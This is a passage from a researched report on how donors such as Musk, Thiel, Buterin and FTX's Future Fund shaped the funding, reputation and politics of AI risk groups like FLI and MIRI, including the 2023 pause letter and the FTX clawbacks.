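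AI researchers objected to both the warnings and the people making them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had spoken at the 2007 Summit, complained in November 2014 that prominent people from outside AI were spreading fear about it. He thought they were mistaking progress on particular tasks, such as recognizing images, for progress towards machines with intentions of their own, and that nobody needed to worry about malevolent AI for centuries. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Both mostly argued that the danger was far off, and neither showed that a machine with badly chosen goals would be harmless.

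FLI used milder language. Its announcement of the $10 million gift, which Siegel reproduces, describes steady progress in AI and broad agreement among researchers that AI's effect on society would grow. A researcher who found Musk's talk of a demon ridiculous could sign FLI's earlier call for research without embarrassment, and many did. In this case the donor followed the group, as Musk adopted FLI's milder language when he announced the gift.

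The gift drew press coverage that a list of research priorities probably would not have. Within a week, Galef could point supporters to nine articles in eight publications, including Wired, TechCrunch and the Christian Science Monitor. The Puerto Rico conference did more to attract academics' attention. Nate Soares of MIRI later described it as a turning point that began serious academic interest in AI risk, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. Musk's presence may have helped there too, though most of the guests were researchers who could judge the subject for themselves.

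Musk's association with FLI lasted much longer than the grants. He remained an external adviser and gave FLI another $4 million in 2021. In early 2023, VICE World News reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a far-right Swedish media outlet and then withdrawn the offer. The article opened by describing FLI as a nonprofit that had received millions from Musk. Tegmark objected that Musk was only one of many supporters and played no part in FLI's grants. Much further down, the article also named Vitalik Buterin as a donor and put his 2021 gift at $25 million, far more than Musk had given in total.

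### The 2023 letter and its famous signatory

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter calling on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 people had signed it by publication, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Musk. FLI soon counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories.

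Musk dominated the headlines about the open letter. The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* mentioned the other signatories, but The Star's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023) attributed the letter to him. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described him as a backer, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* described him as a signatory. These four headlines are a small sample, but they come from very different publications, and none mentions FLI or Bengio, one of the most respected scientists in the field.

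Somebody shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added false signatures, including those of the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Anthony Aguirre of FLI said that staff had verified all the best-known signatories but could not verify the whole list (Carrier Management, 2023).

Several scientists whose work FLI cited in the letter also objected to it. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a well-known paper on the harms of language models, told Reuters that the letter took many questionable ideas as given and promoted priorities that benefited FLI's supporters. In a joint statement, she and her co-authors, including Gebru, rejected the idea that society should adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who studies misinformation, called it "pretty rich" for Musk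 to sign a warning about propaganda, given reports that misinformation on Twitter had increased since he bought it. She also said Twitter's plan to charge researchers for data had already affected her work.

Dori-Hacohen's complaint about Musk shows how his name hurt FLI. She had argued in her own research that AI might worsen existential risks, so she was closer to FLI's position than most critics were, and part of her objection was to Musk's conduct. Mitchell's criticism would have applied to the letter no matter who signed it.

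FLI replied that it took present harms seriously and had supported rules that address them, including the EU's AI Act. Tegmark added that citing a paper meant only that its authors supported the sentence that cited it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and another of the scientists FLI cited, defended the letter.

### Whether Musk was behind the letter

Narayan, Hu and colleagues wrote in *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’*, a Reuters report from the week of the letter, that the Musk Foundation was FLI's primary funder. They cited the EU Transparency Register, a public database in which organizations that lobby EU institutions declare their funding sources. Reuters corrected the description in its later article to "a major, not the primary donor".

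The register made Musk look like the dominant donor. According to PC Gamer, it listed €3,531,696 from the Musk Foundation in 2021, more than from any other donor it named. That is almost exactly $4 million at the exchange rate on the last day of 2021. *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022) reports the same sum from the foundation's tax filing. It was about 2.5% of what the foundation gave to nonprofits that year. But Buterin also made his much larger gift to FLI in 2021, so the register's list of donors must have been incomplete, and reporters who trusted it reasonably but wrongly concluded that Musk was the dominant donor.

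FLI's finances in the year before the letter weaken the claim further. In its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), FLI declared that it had received no gift above €20,000 in 2022. FLI reported this itself, before its accounts for the year had been audited. If it is correct, Musk had not given FLI a significant sum for more than a year when the letter appeared, and FLI could pay for the campaign from existing funds.

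Musk also had a motive unrelated to his donations. He had helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. According to Semafor, he had told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had fallen fatally behind Google and had proposed running it himself, but the other founders refused. Semafor treated his signature on a letter that singled out OpenAI's newest model as part of this feud.

The terms of the pause would have suited a newcomer such as Musk, though he would have gained only a little time, not a lead. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to stop only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, which very few companies could attempt. A company with no such model could have spent the six months hiring people and buying chips without breaking the pause. FLI argued in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that six months would not be long enough for anybody to catch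 up. It made this point about rival countries, but it applies equally to Musk.

Tegmark called the suspicion "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. FLI says its staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and that other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. FLI has an obvious interest in this version, but nobody has produced evidence against it. Bengio and Russell also had their own reasons to worry about powerful AI and no stake in Musk's quarrel with Altman.

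That June, Fortune (2023) reported Musk as saying that he had never thought anyone would agree to the pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought FLI had probably meant the letter to start a conversation. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because the research would continue in China.

### xAI and the signature

Musk's conduct soon gave the critics a stronger argument than the funding had. In July 2023 he announced xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. Metz and McBride (2023) reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* that he had registered the company in Nevada in March, the month of the letter, and had reportedly bought thousands of Nvidia processors for it by April. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and of Inflection, an AI company that competed with xAI, said he looked "a little bit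 askance" at someone who signed a call for a pause while speeding up his own effort.

The question came up again in 2026, when Musk testified in his lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business. OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of the trial. That account also reports that he signed shortly before he incorporated xAI. But the company's Nevada registration is dated 9 March and the letter 22 March, so he already had the company unless he signed a draft about two weeks early. OpenAI has an interest in the story because it argues that the lawsuit is meant to help xAI, as Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported. It had also subpoenaed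 AI safety groups, including FLI, about their ties to Musk.

Six months after the letter, Tegmark was still defending Musk. In an interview reproduced by AIPressRoom, he said that Musk of course wanted a pause, but that without one "he feels he has to also stay in the game". Friendship explains this tolerance at least as well as the hope of another donation does. FLI already had Buterin's money and did not need another gift. Tegmark also made the same excuse for other heads of AI companies, who were not donors, and said he had known many of them for years.

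The evidence suggests that Musk lent FLI his fame more than he chose its message. FLI wrote the letter and asked him to sign it, and his signature drew far more attention than a list of professors would have. But FLI then had to spend part of the most important week in its history answering questions about him. It could have published the letter without his name, so this was partly its own choice.

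### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

FLI's next large appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This went further than FLI's earlier call for a six-month pause, because the ban had no fixed end date.

FLI had also changed the kind of people it put forward. A banner on its website described the signatories as a "stunningly broad coalition" of AI researchers, faith leaders, business pioneers, policymakers, national security staff and actors. Hinton signed, although he had not thought the 2023 pause made sense, and so did Bengio and Wozniak. Other signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and people who had served Democratic presidents. News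 reports led with the royal couple and Bannon.

The statement still relied on famous names for much of its effect, but the famous people were no longer the donors. A reporter could not have learned from a list of FLI's funders what Prince Harry or Bannon stood to gain from a ban on superintelligence. The variety of signatories also made it hard to present the statement as one person's project, as headline writers had done with the pause letter. FLI still featured Musk publicly. The banner announcing the statement appeared above its profile of him, *Elon Musk*, which describes his cars, solar panels and rockets and credits him with drawing attention to AI risk, but does not mention xAI.

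By 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could also pay for more of its own publicity. According to its *Finances* page, it spent $5.8 million on media and outreach that year, more than Musk's entire 2021 gift, and covered most of the year's costs from savings that came largely from Buterin. It now refuses donations from AI companies, including Musk's. FLI says Buterin has no role in its decisions, and his money could pay for the campaign without him appearing on stage or at the top of a list of signatures. He is also much less famous than Musk, which may be an advantage in a donor.

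## The political labels attached to donors and to the groups they funded

A donor's politics can affect a group's public image for years. Since 2005, outsiders have called AI risk organizations libertarian and accused them of spreading a billionaires' ideology and of plotting to regulate the AI industry. Some of these labels came from what the donors believed, and others from what the groups asked governments to do. The two kinds of label often contradicted each other.

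### The libertarian label

The first political label came with Thiel, who wrote in 2009, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." *Come With Us If You Want to Live*, a 2015 report in Harper's, placed MIRI "among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley". Its writer, a democratic socialist who had been arrested at an Occupy Wall Street march, came to the subject by reading transcripts of Thiel's Stanford lectures on the blog of a student, Blake Masters. Masters called himself a libertarian and linked to LessWrong. The writer then met Michael Vassar, SIAI's former president, at a conference about living forever, and later visited MIRI.

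The connections the writer found were real. Vassar had left SIAI to start MetaMed with Tallinn and $500,000 from Thiel. The company researched patients' illnesses for them. At a workshop run by CFAR, MIRI's sister charity, the writer met an eighteen-year-old whom Thiel had paid $100,000 to leave college and start a company. He also took a class from the founder of Leverage Research, another nonprofit that Thiel funded.

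These links were financial and personal, but MIRI's ideas were harder to label politically. Yudkowsky talked to the writer mostly about probability, game theory and AI with stable goals. One of his proposals for a Friendly AI, "coherent extrapolated volition", would have the machine work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. This is an odd project for a libertarian because the AI would act on the considered wishes of the whole species.

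The same article gives the nearest thing to a measurement, a 2013 survey of LessWrong's readers with 1,636 responses. Forty people called themselves reactionaries, a mixture that included monarchists and scientific racists. Another 42 were "futarchists", who want betting markets to choose policies. Together they made up 5% of respondents, so the factions that made for the most colourful journalism were small. But the survey is a poor guide to the field's politics, because it covered a website's readers, who chose whether to answer, and only 55% of respondents were American. Testing the libertarian label would require knowing how the organizations' staff voted or what they thought of regulation, which a count of small factions doesn't show.

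### A billionaires' ideology

Critics on the left later extended the label from one donor to a whole class of donors. The best-known example is Gebru and Torres's paper, which lists wealthy believers. Critics have made a related argument about longtermism, the view that people have a strong moral duty to those who will live thousands or millions of years from now. They told Deccan Herald, for a 2025 feature on Musk, that wealthy technologists like longtermism because it makes their own projects look moral. Mollie Gleiberman, an anthropologist at the University of Antwerp who studies effective altruism, points out that some of those who warn about superintelligent AI, including Musk, are also building it.

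Musk said and did much that these critics could cite. He called William MacAskill's 2022 book on longtermism "a close match to my philosophy". He also applied the field's central idea to his own political causes, saying that falling birth rates were a bigger risk to civilization than global warming and that the greatest existential danger was an AI with the "woke mind virus" programmed into it. In 2025 he ran President Trump's cost-cutting programme and boasted of feeding USAID, the American foreign aid agency, "into the wood chipper".

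The philosophers whose ideas Musk praised did not accept the association. MacAskill told the paper that protecting the future requires international cooperation, and therefore keeping the institutions that make it possible. Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay inspired effective altruism, said an altruist would have paid more attention to the people the aid cuts hurt. Bostrom doubted that Musk followed any school of thought. Tegmark, who had accepted money from Musk, was gentler, saying that people could "quibble about his methods and politics" but that Musk's concern for the long-term future had not changed.

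Musk gave to FLI in 2015 and 2021 and endorsed Trump in July 2024, so FLI became associated with political views he had not publicly adopted when he gave. No policy for screening gifts would have prevented this, and returning money spent years earlier would have changed little.

The label fairly describes how some donors used the ideas. It is less useful for describing what the groups wanted, because the people on Gebru and Torres's list disagree about so much. Even Thiel and Musk, who have both been close to Trump, have taken opposite sides on whether to slow AI down.

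### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

On the right, David Sacks, Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, in November 2025 blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network that he said effective altruist billionaires had funded. A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and the term is usually derogatory. Sacks's charge, reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), relied on Weiss-Blatt's map of the field's funding.

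Talk of a plot makes the charge sound weaker than it is. A few donors with a shared philosophy gave more than $1 billion to hundreds of groups. A senator who hears the same warning from a university laboratory, a think tank and a campaign group may count three independent opinions, even though the same donor funded all three. The donors are unelected, yet the rules these groups want would bind a whole industry and, in Sacks's view, help China overtake the United States. As evidence that the money had worked, he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States.

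The polling is the weakest part of Sacks's argument. The two countries differ in many ways besides the number of effective altruist grants, and it would be more useful to compare the United States with other rich democracies where these donors had spent little. His argument also depends on Americans sharing the donors' fears, and most don't seem to. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses. Those worries are much closer to the everyday harms that, according to Ahmed, receive far less of the money.

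Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure covers money for studying AI risk as well as reducing it, so the total was not a publicity budget. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor, has funded technical research, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, that leaders in both parties shared this view, and that the organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work". Adelstein argued more generally that a risk is no less serious because some rich people agree that it exists. He's right, but this doesn't fully answer Sacks's argument about why the public distrusts AI, because donors can make even a true belief popular.

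Weiss-Blatt calls the network "top down", while Adelstein calls it "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks suggest. Both could be right, because hundreds of groups can depend on a few wealthy donors without anyone coordinating what they do, which is roughly what the dependence view predicts. Sacks is right that shared funding can make a field look more independent than it is, but he didn't offer the evidence needed to support his larger claim that the money manufactured the public's distrust.

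By December 2025, Sacks was facing criticism over his own extensive AI investments (Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025). Those investments don't refute him, but anyone who discounts the safety groups' arguments because of who funded them should discount his for the same reason. In October 2025, he and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had separately suggested that some safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaires. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that safety groups saw this as an attempt to intimidate critics.

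Whether the effective altruist label fits also depends on which donors one counts. Roytburg, citing Weiss-Blatt's research, names Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Gebru and Torres list the first three along with Thiel and Musk. Thiel was SIAI's main patron before effective altruism was a movement, and he had worked with Sacks at PayPal. Leaving out Thiel and Musk makes the field look much more like the project of a single movement than its history suggests.

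### Thiel's case against his former grantees

In September 2025, in the first of a series of lectures on the Antichrist, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whom he had once funded. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quoted the remark from recordings that the Washington Post obtained.

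Thiel's theology rests on an argument about stagnation and political power. He believes that technological progress has stalled nearly everywhere except in computing. He expects that without growth, people will fight over a fixed stock of wealth and governments will become more authoritarian. He accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks stagnation is worse. Restraining AI everywhere for the sake of safety would require an authority with global reach, which he thinks would be a tyranny.

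Peter Thiel took the lectures to Paris, Rome and, in the autumn of 2026, Nashville, where he told a private audience that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) also describes how isolated this has left him. That September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and both Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

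Unlike the earlier labels, Thiel's responds to what safety advocates want, regardless of who funds them. It is wildly exaggerated. As Fortune observed, calling researchers "legionnaires" of the Antichrist turns a policy disagreement into a cosmic one, and his argument also covers people who support the EU's AI Act or outside audits of OpenAI. But he is right that Yudkowsky wants international control of AI.

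### What MIRI and FLI asked governments to do

For most of its first decade, SIAI's stated aims were about software, theory and a community of researchers, with no role for governments. A group that expects to solve a problem by writing the right program has little reason to lobby anyone, whatever its politics. Someone who knew only that Thiel was funding SIAI could easily have taken the lack of a role for governments as a sign of libertarianism.

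Yudkowsky's position became political as his hopes for the research faded. In 2025 he argued in The Atlantic for an end to the race for superintelligence "by international treaty, reining in all the companies simultaneously". Few proposals in the AI debate would give governments more power over private companies, and this is nearly the opposite of what Thiel wants. If Thiel's money had influenced Yudkowsky's politics, the influence should have been visible here. This is only modest evidence against donor control, since Thiel's foundation had stopped giving ten years earlier and neither man had anything left to lose by disagreeing. It is much better evidence that outsiders couldn't have predicted the group's politics from its patron's.

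FLI turned to governments sooner. It backed parts of the EU's AI Act, called for the 2023 pause and the 2025 ban on superintelligence, and has campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 it helped sponsor a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials urged countries to start negotiating such a treaty. Musk, its most famous donor, was meanwhile complaining that the growth of regulation would eventually make very large projects illegal and keep people from reaching Mars. His support for the pause and for Amodei's proposal suggests that he and FLI have been much closer on AI itself. They differed about regulation in general, and FLI's requests followed its own concerns.

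### Republicans, Democrats and FLI

Steve Bannon and officials from Democratic administrations had all signed the 2025 statement. FLI went further in early January 2026, when it brought about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel to discuss AI. None of them knew beforehand who else was coming. Conservative academics and church leaders sat with union officials and progressive organizers.

Their work became the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI released on 4 March. FLI's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), gives the number of principles as 33, while *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), a news agency report in Dawn, gives it as 34. The principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI, compulsory labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms.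 Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed the declaration, as did Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

FLI reported that 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Such broad support is hard to square with the idea of a partisan plot, but few people would probably disagree with that statement, and agreeing with it doesn't show whether voters want executives in prison. The announcement also quotes FLI's chief executive, Aguirre, on the danger of concentrating power in "a handful of billionaires and their machines". FLI itself was funded largely by the cryptocurrency fortune of one donor, Buterin, who has objected to FLI's politics.

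By 2026, FLI's allies were using the label "transhumanist" to attack its opponents. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that supported the declaration, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person". Transhumanists had co-sponsored the first Singularity Summit with SIAI twenty years earlier, and Tegmark, who helped to coordinate the declaration, had spoken at the 2011 Summit.

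Five days later FLI announced an agreement with Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida. He had told state agencies to work with FLI on a course that teaches crisis counsellors to recognize harm from AI chatbots, and on a form that lets parents, teachers or anyone else report such harm to the state. *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner* (Hardin, 2026) calls it the first formal partnership of its kind between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organization.

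DeSantis was a useful ally to FLI because he was a Republican who disagreed with Trump about AI. In January he used his last state-of-the-state address to call again for regulation, while Trump was trying to stop states from making their own AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on ‘Real Perils’ of AI, Data Centers* (2026). He had also proposed a law requiring parental consent for children to use chatbots. In October, after the partnership's launch, he was still voicing concerns at odds with the president's position, according to Creative Loafing Tampa's *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman* (2026). Sacks, by contrast, treated calls for stronger safety measures as giving up the race with China, as Fortune (2026) reported. Republicans therefore disagree about AI rules, and a party label explains little about FLI.

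The Florida work is about teenagers who become attached to chatbots, with no mention of superintelligence or extinction. This harm troubles people who have never heard of Yudkowsky, and FLI found its new allies partly by talking about what they already cared about. Its Protect What's Human advertising campaign, with a budget of up to $8 million, ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which were electing a senator that November. This change in FLI's agenda seems to have been prompted by voters and allies, and no donor is known to have asked for it.

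It also complicates Adelstein's reply to Sacks. In 2025 Adelstein could say that the public and the billionaires worried about different things, but a few months later FLI was spending its donor's money on the public's worries. That looks more like following public opinion than creating it, although advertising can do both.

Sacks could fairly call the coalition top down, since FLI invited the guests and paid for the advertisements. But the unions and churches had their own members and income, so they could leave whenever they liked, which a small nonprofit on a two-year grant can't easily do. FLI has also kept its older concern. In September 2026 Aguirre warned that unchecked development could leave machines running civilization, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026).

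### New names

Some organizations have changed their names, with mixed results. When SIAI became MIRI in January 2013, it dropped the word "Singularity," which had tied it to Kurzweil and the Summit, but two years later Harper's was still writing about "apocalyptic libertarians."

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, later in the same month as Sacks's attack. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a large foundation needs more than a couple of weeks to choose a new name. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in a 2026 interview that the name of effective altruism, the movement it grew out of, "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", though he defended the movement's goal. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* notes that sympathy for effective altruism among the organization's founders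 and early staff put it years ahead on AI safety and also made it a target.

The baggage Berger described belonged to effective altruism, which had never been part of the name "Open Philanthropy." A new name could do little to change a reputation based on the foundation's history and choice of grants. About half of the $2 billion it expected to give in 2026 was going to global health charities that GiveWell recommends, the most traditional form of effective altruism.

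Berger also rejected a newer label in the same interview, saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Critics who once asked whether AI risk organizations were too close to libertarians or effective altruists had begun to ask whether they were too close to AI companies.

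## What it cost when a donor collapsed, left or became an opponent

The harm from losing a donor is easier to measure than the harm from labels such as "libertarian" and "doomer", because it includes unpaid grants and legal demands. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, and the Future Fund collapsed with it. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and sued it in 2024. In 2025, while still fighting that lawsuit, OpenAI sent legal demands to nonprofits it suspected him of backing.

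### What the Future Fund promised and paid

The Future Fund lasted less than nine months. When its staff launched it in February 2022, they planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle spend up to $1 billion, according to FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund*. The fund's mid-June update, *We appreciate you!* (2022), counts 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, with another $25 million or so likely to follow. The 76 that concerned AI came to $20 million, about 15% of the money and less than the fund gave to either work on biological risks or effective altruism itself.

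The fund's own staff chose very few of the AI projects. They had given more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, and the regrantors picked 60 of the 76 projects. Staff checked these choices mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. Contrary to the donor-control view, the fund decided how much money the field got but mostly let other people decide what the field should study.

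The staff also kept the regrantors' names private. Commenters on the update defended this, saying that applicants would flatter anyone known to have money. One had heard from a former grantmaker who left the job partly because of the flattery. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the dependence view.

On 11 November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the fund's staff resigned. Some researchers at leading universities never received money the fund had promised them, while others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023).

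The money the fund had not yet promised to anyone was probably the larger loss. If it had spent $1 billion a year and kept the same share for AI, the field would have received about $150 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grants to the field totaled $330 million up to 2023. But $1 billion was the most the staff thought possible, so the real loss was probably much smaller. People who raised money for effective altruist charities said that by far the biggest effect of the collapse was that FTX had stopped giving.

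### How a clawback works

Groups that had already been paid had a different problem, the clawback, a legal demand by a bankrupt donor's estate for the return of past gifts. When an American company goes bankrupt, its estate collects what it can for creditors. Federal law lets the estate undo some payments the company made in the two years before it filed, including those meant to cheat creditors and those it made while insolvent without getting similar value in return.

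A supplier who delivered goods in good faith can usually keep the money, but a charity can't use that defence, however honest it was, because it gave the donor nothing in exchange. The charity can still owe the money after spending it, and may have to find the sum elsewhere. A 1998 law protects many gifts by individuals, but not gifts by companies or gifts made with intent to defraud.

The resulting burden on charities looks unfair, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit project behind LessWrong, thinks this part of the law is broken. One person who replied to him doubted that any workable reform would have helped Lightcone much, because its FTX money had all arrived within about seven months in 2022. If gifts made so close to a bankruptcy were safe, the owners of a failing company would have a reason to give everything to their favourite causes. The charities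 also got some good out of the money, while the people FTX had cheated got nothing. This is a strong argument even when the charity did nothing wrong.

FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. Its lawyers pursued the largest first, and by spring 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing anyone, according to the court-appointed examiner's *FTX Examiner Report*. The lawyers decided that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth. Even so, Open Philanthropy's legal team, which was tracking the case for affected charities, knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment. Nearly half of the Future Fund's first 262 awards were below that size.

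The FTX estate had two years to sue grant recipients. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that when the deadline passed in November 2024, most recipients the estate had not sued were safe, unless they had signed an agreement extending it. Recipients outside the United States may face longer limits. One person who commented on the news had already given away an entire grant to GiveWell's recommended charities and the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly.

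### Which grantees could afford to repay

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group founded by Paul Christiano, repaid its FTX grant with little difficulty. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. It had spent little of the grant, and its other supporters were happy to replace the money. ARC acknowledged that the question of whether to repay was harder for groups that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started.

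By the time FTX failed, Lightcone had spent almost all of its roughly $4 million in FTX funding on the programmes FTX wanted to support, including offices, LessWrong and a forum for alignment research. It offered the FTX estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it had in cash and assets. The estate refused and sued for about $5 million, including a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid on Lightcone's behalf. Habryka said that Lightcone would fight the claim, and that the deposit had never belonged to Lightcone and was still held by a property title company.

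Long before the lawsuit, Habryka spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers. He recalls that all of them advised him not to answer the estate's letters yet. He followed the advice and later thought it was a mistake. Meanwhile, Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and was in debt until about the third quarter.

The table gives the outcome for four recipients. Effective Ventures was the parent charity of several effective altruist organizations. Neither it nor GiveWell is an AI risk organization, but their cases show how far the estate's claims reached.

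| Recipient | Money from FTX | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | $1.25 million | Returned it all, less legal and administrative costs |
| Effective Ventures (US) | $22.5 million in 2022 | Agreed to repay the full amount |
| GiveWell | $1.5 million, through another charity | Repaid $625,000 in May 2024 |
| Lightcone | About $4 million, plus a $1 million deposit | Offered about $700,000, which the estate refused before suing |

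The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative reported after its settlement that it, too, had returned everything it had received. GiveWell had passed its grant on to charities within months and repaid the estate out of unrestricted funds. GiveWell explained that the settlement meant the estate would not seek money from those charities.

All of this fits resource dependence theory well. Groups with savings or other donors could repay and carry on, and a group with neither could not. The collapse also gave the surviving donors more power. Lightcone asked both of its largest funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. Habryka guessed in *Habryka's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy was paying for the Effective Ventures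 settlement. Someone replied, disclosing only that the money was already secured and would not come from new donations. If Habryka was right, Open Philanthropy's decisions largely determined which of FTX's grantees could afford to settle.

### What FTX did to opinion

FTX's collapse damaged effective altruism's reputation mostly among people who already belonged to the movement. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed effective altruists in December 2022. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports that their satisfaction with the movement had dropped by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. Of the 951 people with scores for both before and after the crisis, 43% gave a lower score afterward and 4% a higher one. More than 30% of respondents had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

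*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports that satisfaction fell further over the next year, from 6.99 to 6.77. The true fall was probably larger, because people who had left the movement in disgust were unlikely to answer either survey.

Outsiders barely noticed the link between FTX's collapse and effective altruism. Of 233 American students interviewed who had heard of effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it was or where they had heard of it. Among members of the general public who knew of the movement, only about 1% mentioned FTX. The few who knew about both thought considerably worse of effective altruism, although the estimate is very uncertain. Polling up to October 2023 showed no dramatic rise in awareness, and only 1% to 3% of Americans seemed to understand the term, according to *Are 1 in 5 Americans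 familiar with EA?*.

These surveys asked about effective altruism, so they are only indirect evidence about AI risk organizations. They also provide little evidence about the views of officials and journalists, who matter far more to a policy group than the average voter does. The people who compiled the results had heard that policy staff were unusually alarmed by FTX, but suspected that effective altruists working in policy overestimated how much anyone else cared. In 2025 critics still included Bankman-Fried among the billionaires they named to discredit the field, which a national poll would not pick up.

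Fundraisers reported that a couple of significant donors became more cautious about paying to build the movement, a few others gave more to replace lost FTX money, and most did not change. They also reported that fundraising for particular causes hardly suffered. Fundraisers had an interest in sounding confident, but AI safety donors do seem to have distinguished between the cause and Sam Bankman-Fried, who had funded some of it.

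### Musk's departure from OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and is now one of the largest AI companies. Its founders first planned to announce $100 million in funding. Elon Musk thought that would make them look hopeless next to their competitors, so he proposed announcing $1 billion and agreed to cover whatever other donors did not give. According to emails that OpenAI released, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk with a blast from the past*, Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave just over $90 million.

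*Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that the figure given at the 2026 trial for Musk's donations to OpenAI was $38 million. That was under 4% of the sum he had wanted to announce but about 30% of the donations OpenAI received, close to Thiel's share of SIAI's donations in 2010. Open Philanthropy came close to matching him with a single grant of $30 million.

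OpenAI also lost staff to Musk. While he sat on its board, he helped Tesla recruit one of OpenAI's scientists, Andrej Karpathy, and he told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem" with it approaching OpenAI's people. Mekelburg and Poritz report in *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* that OpenAI's lawyer put both facts to him at the trial. Musk replied that people should be free to work where they like.

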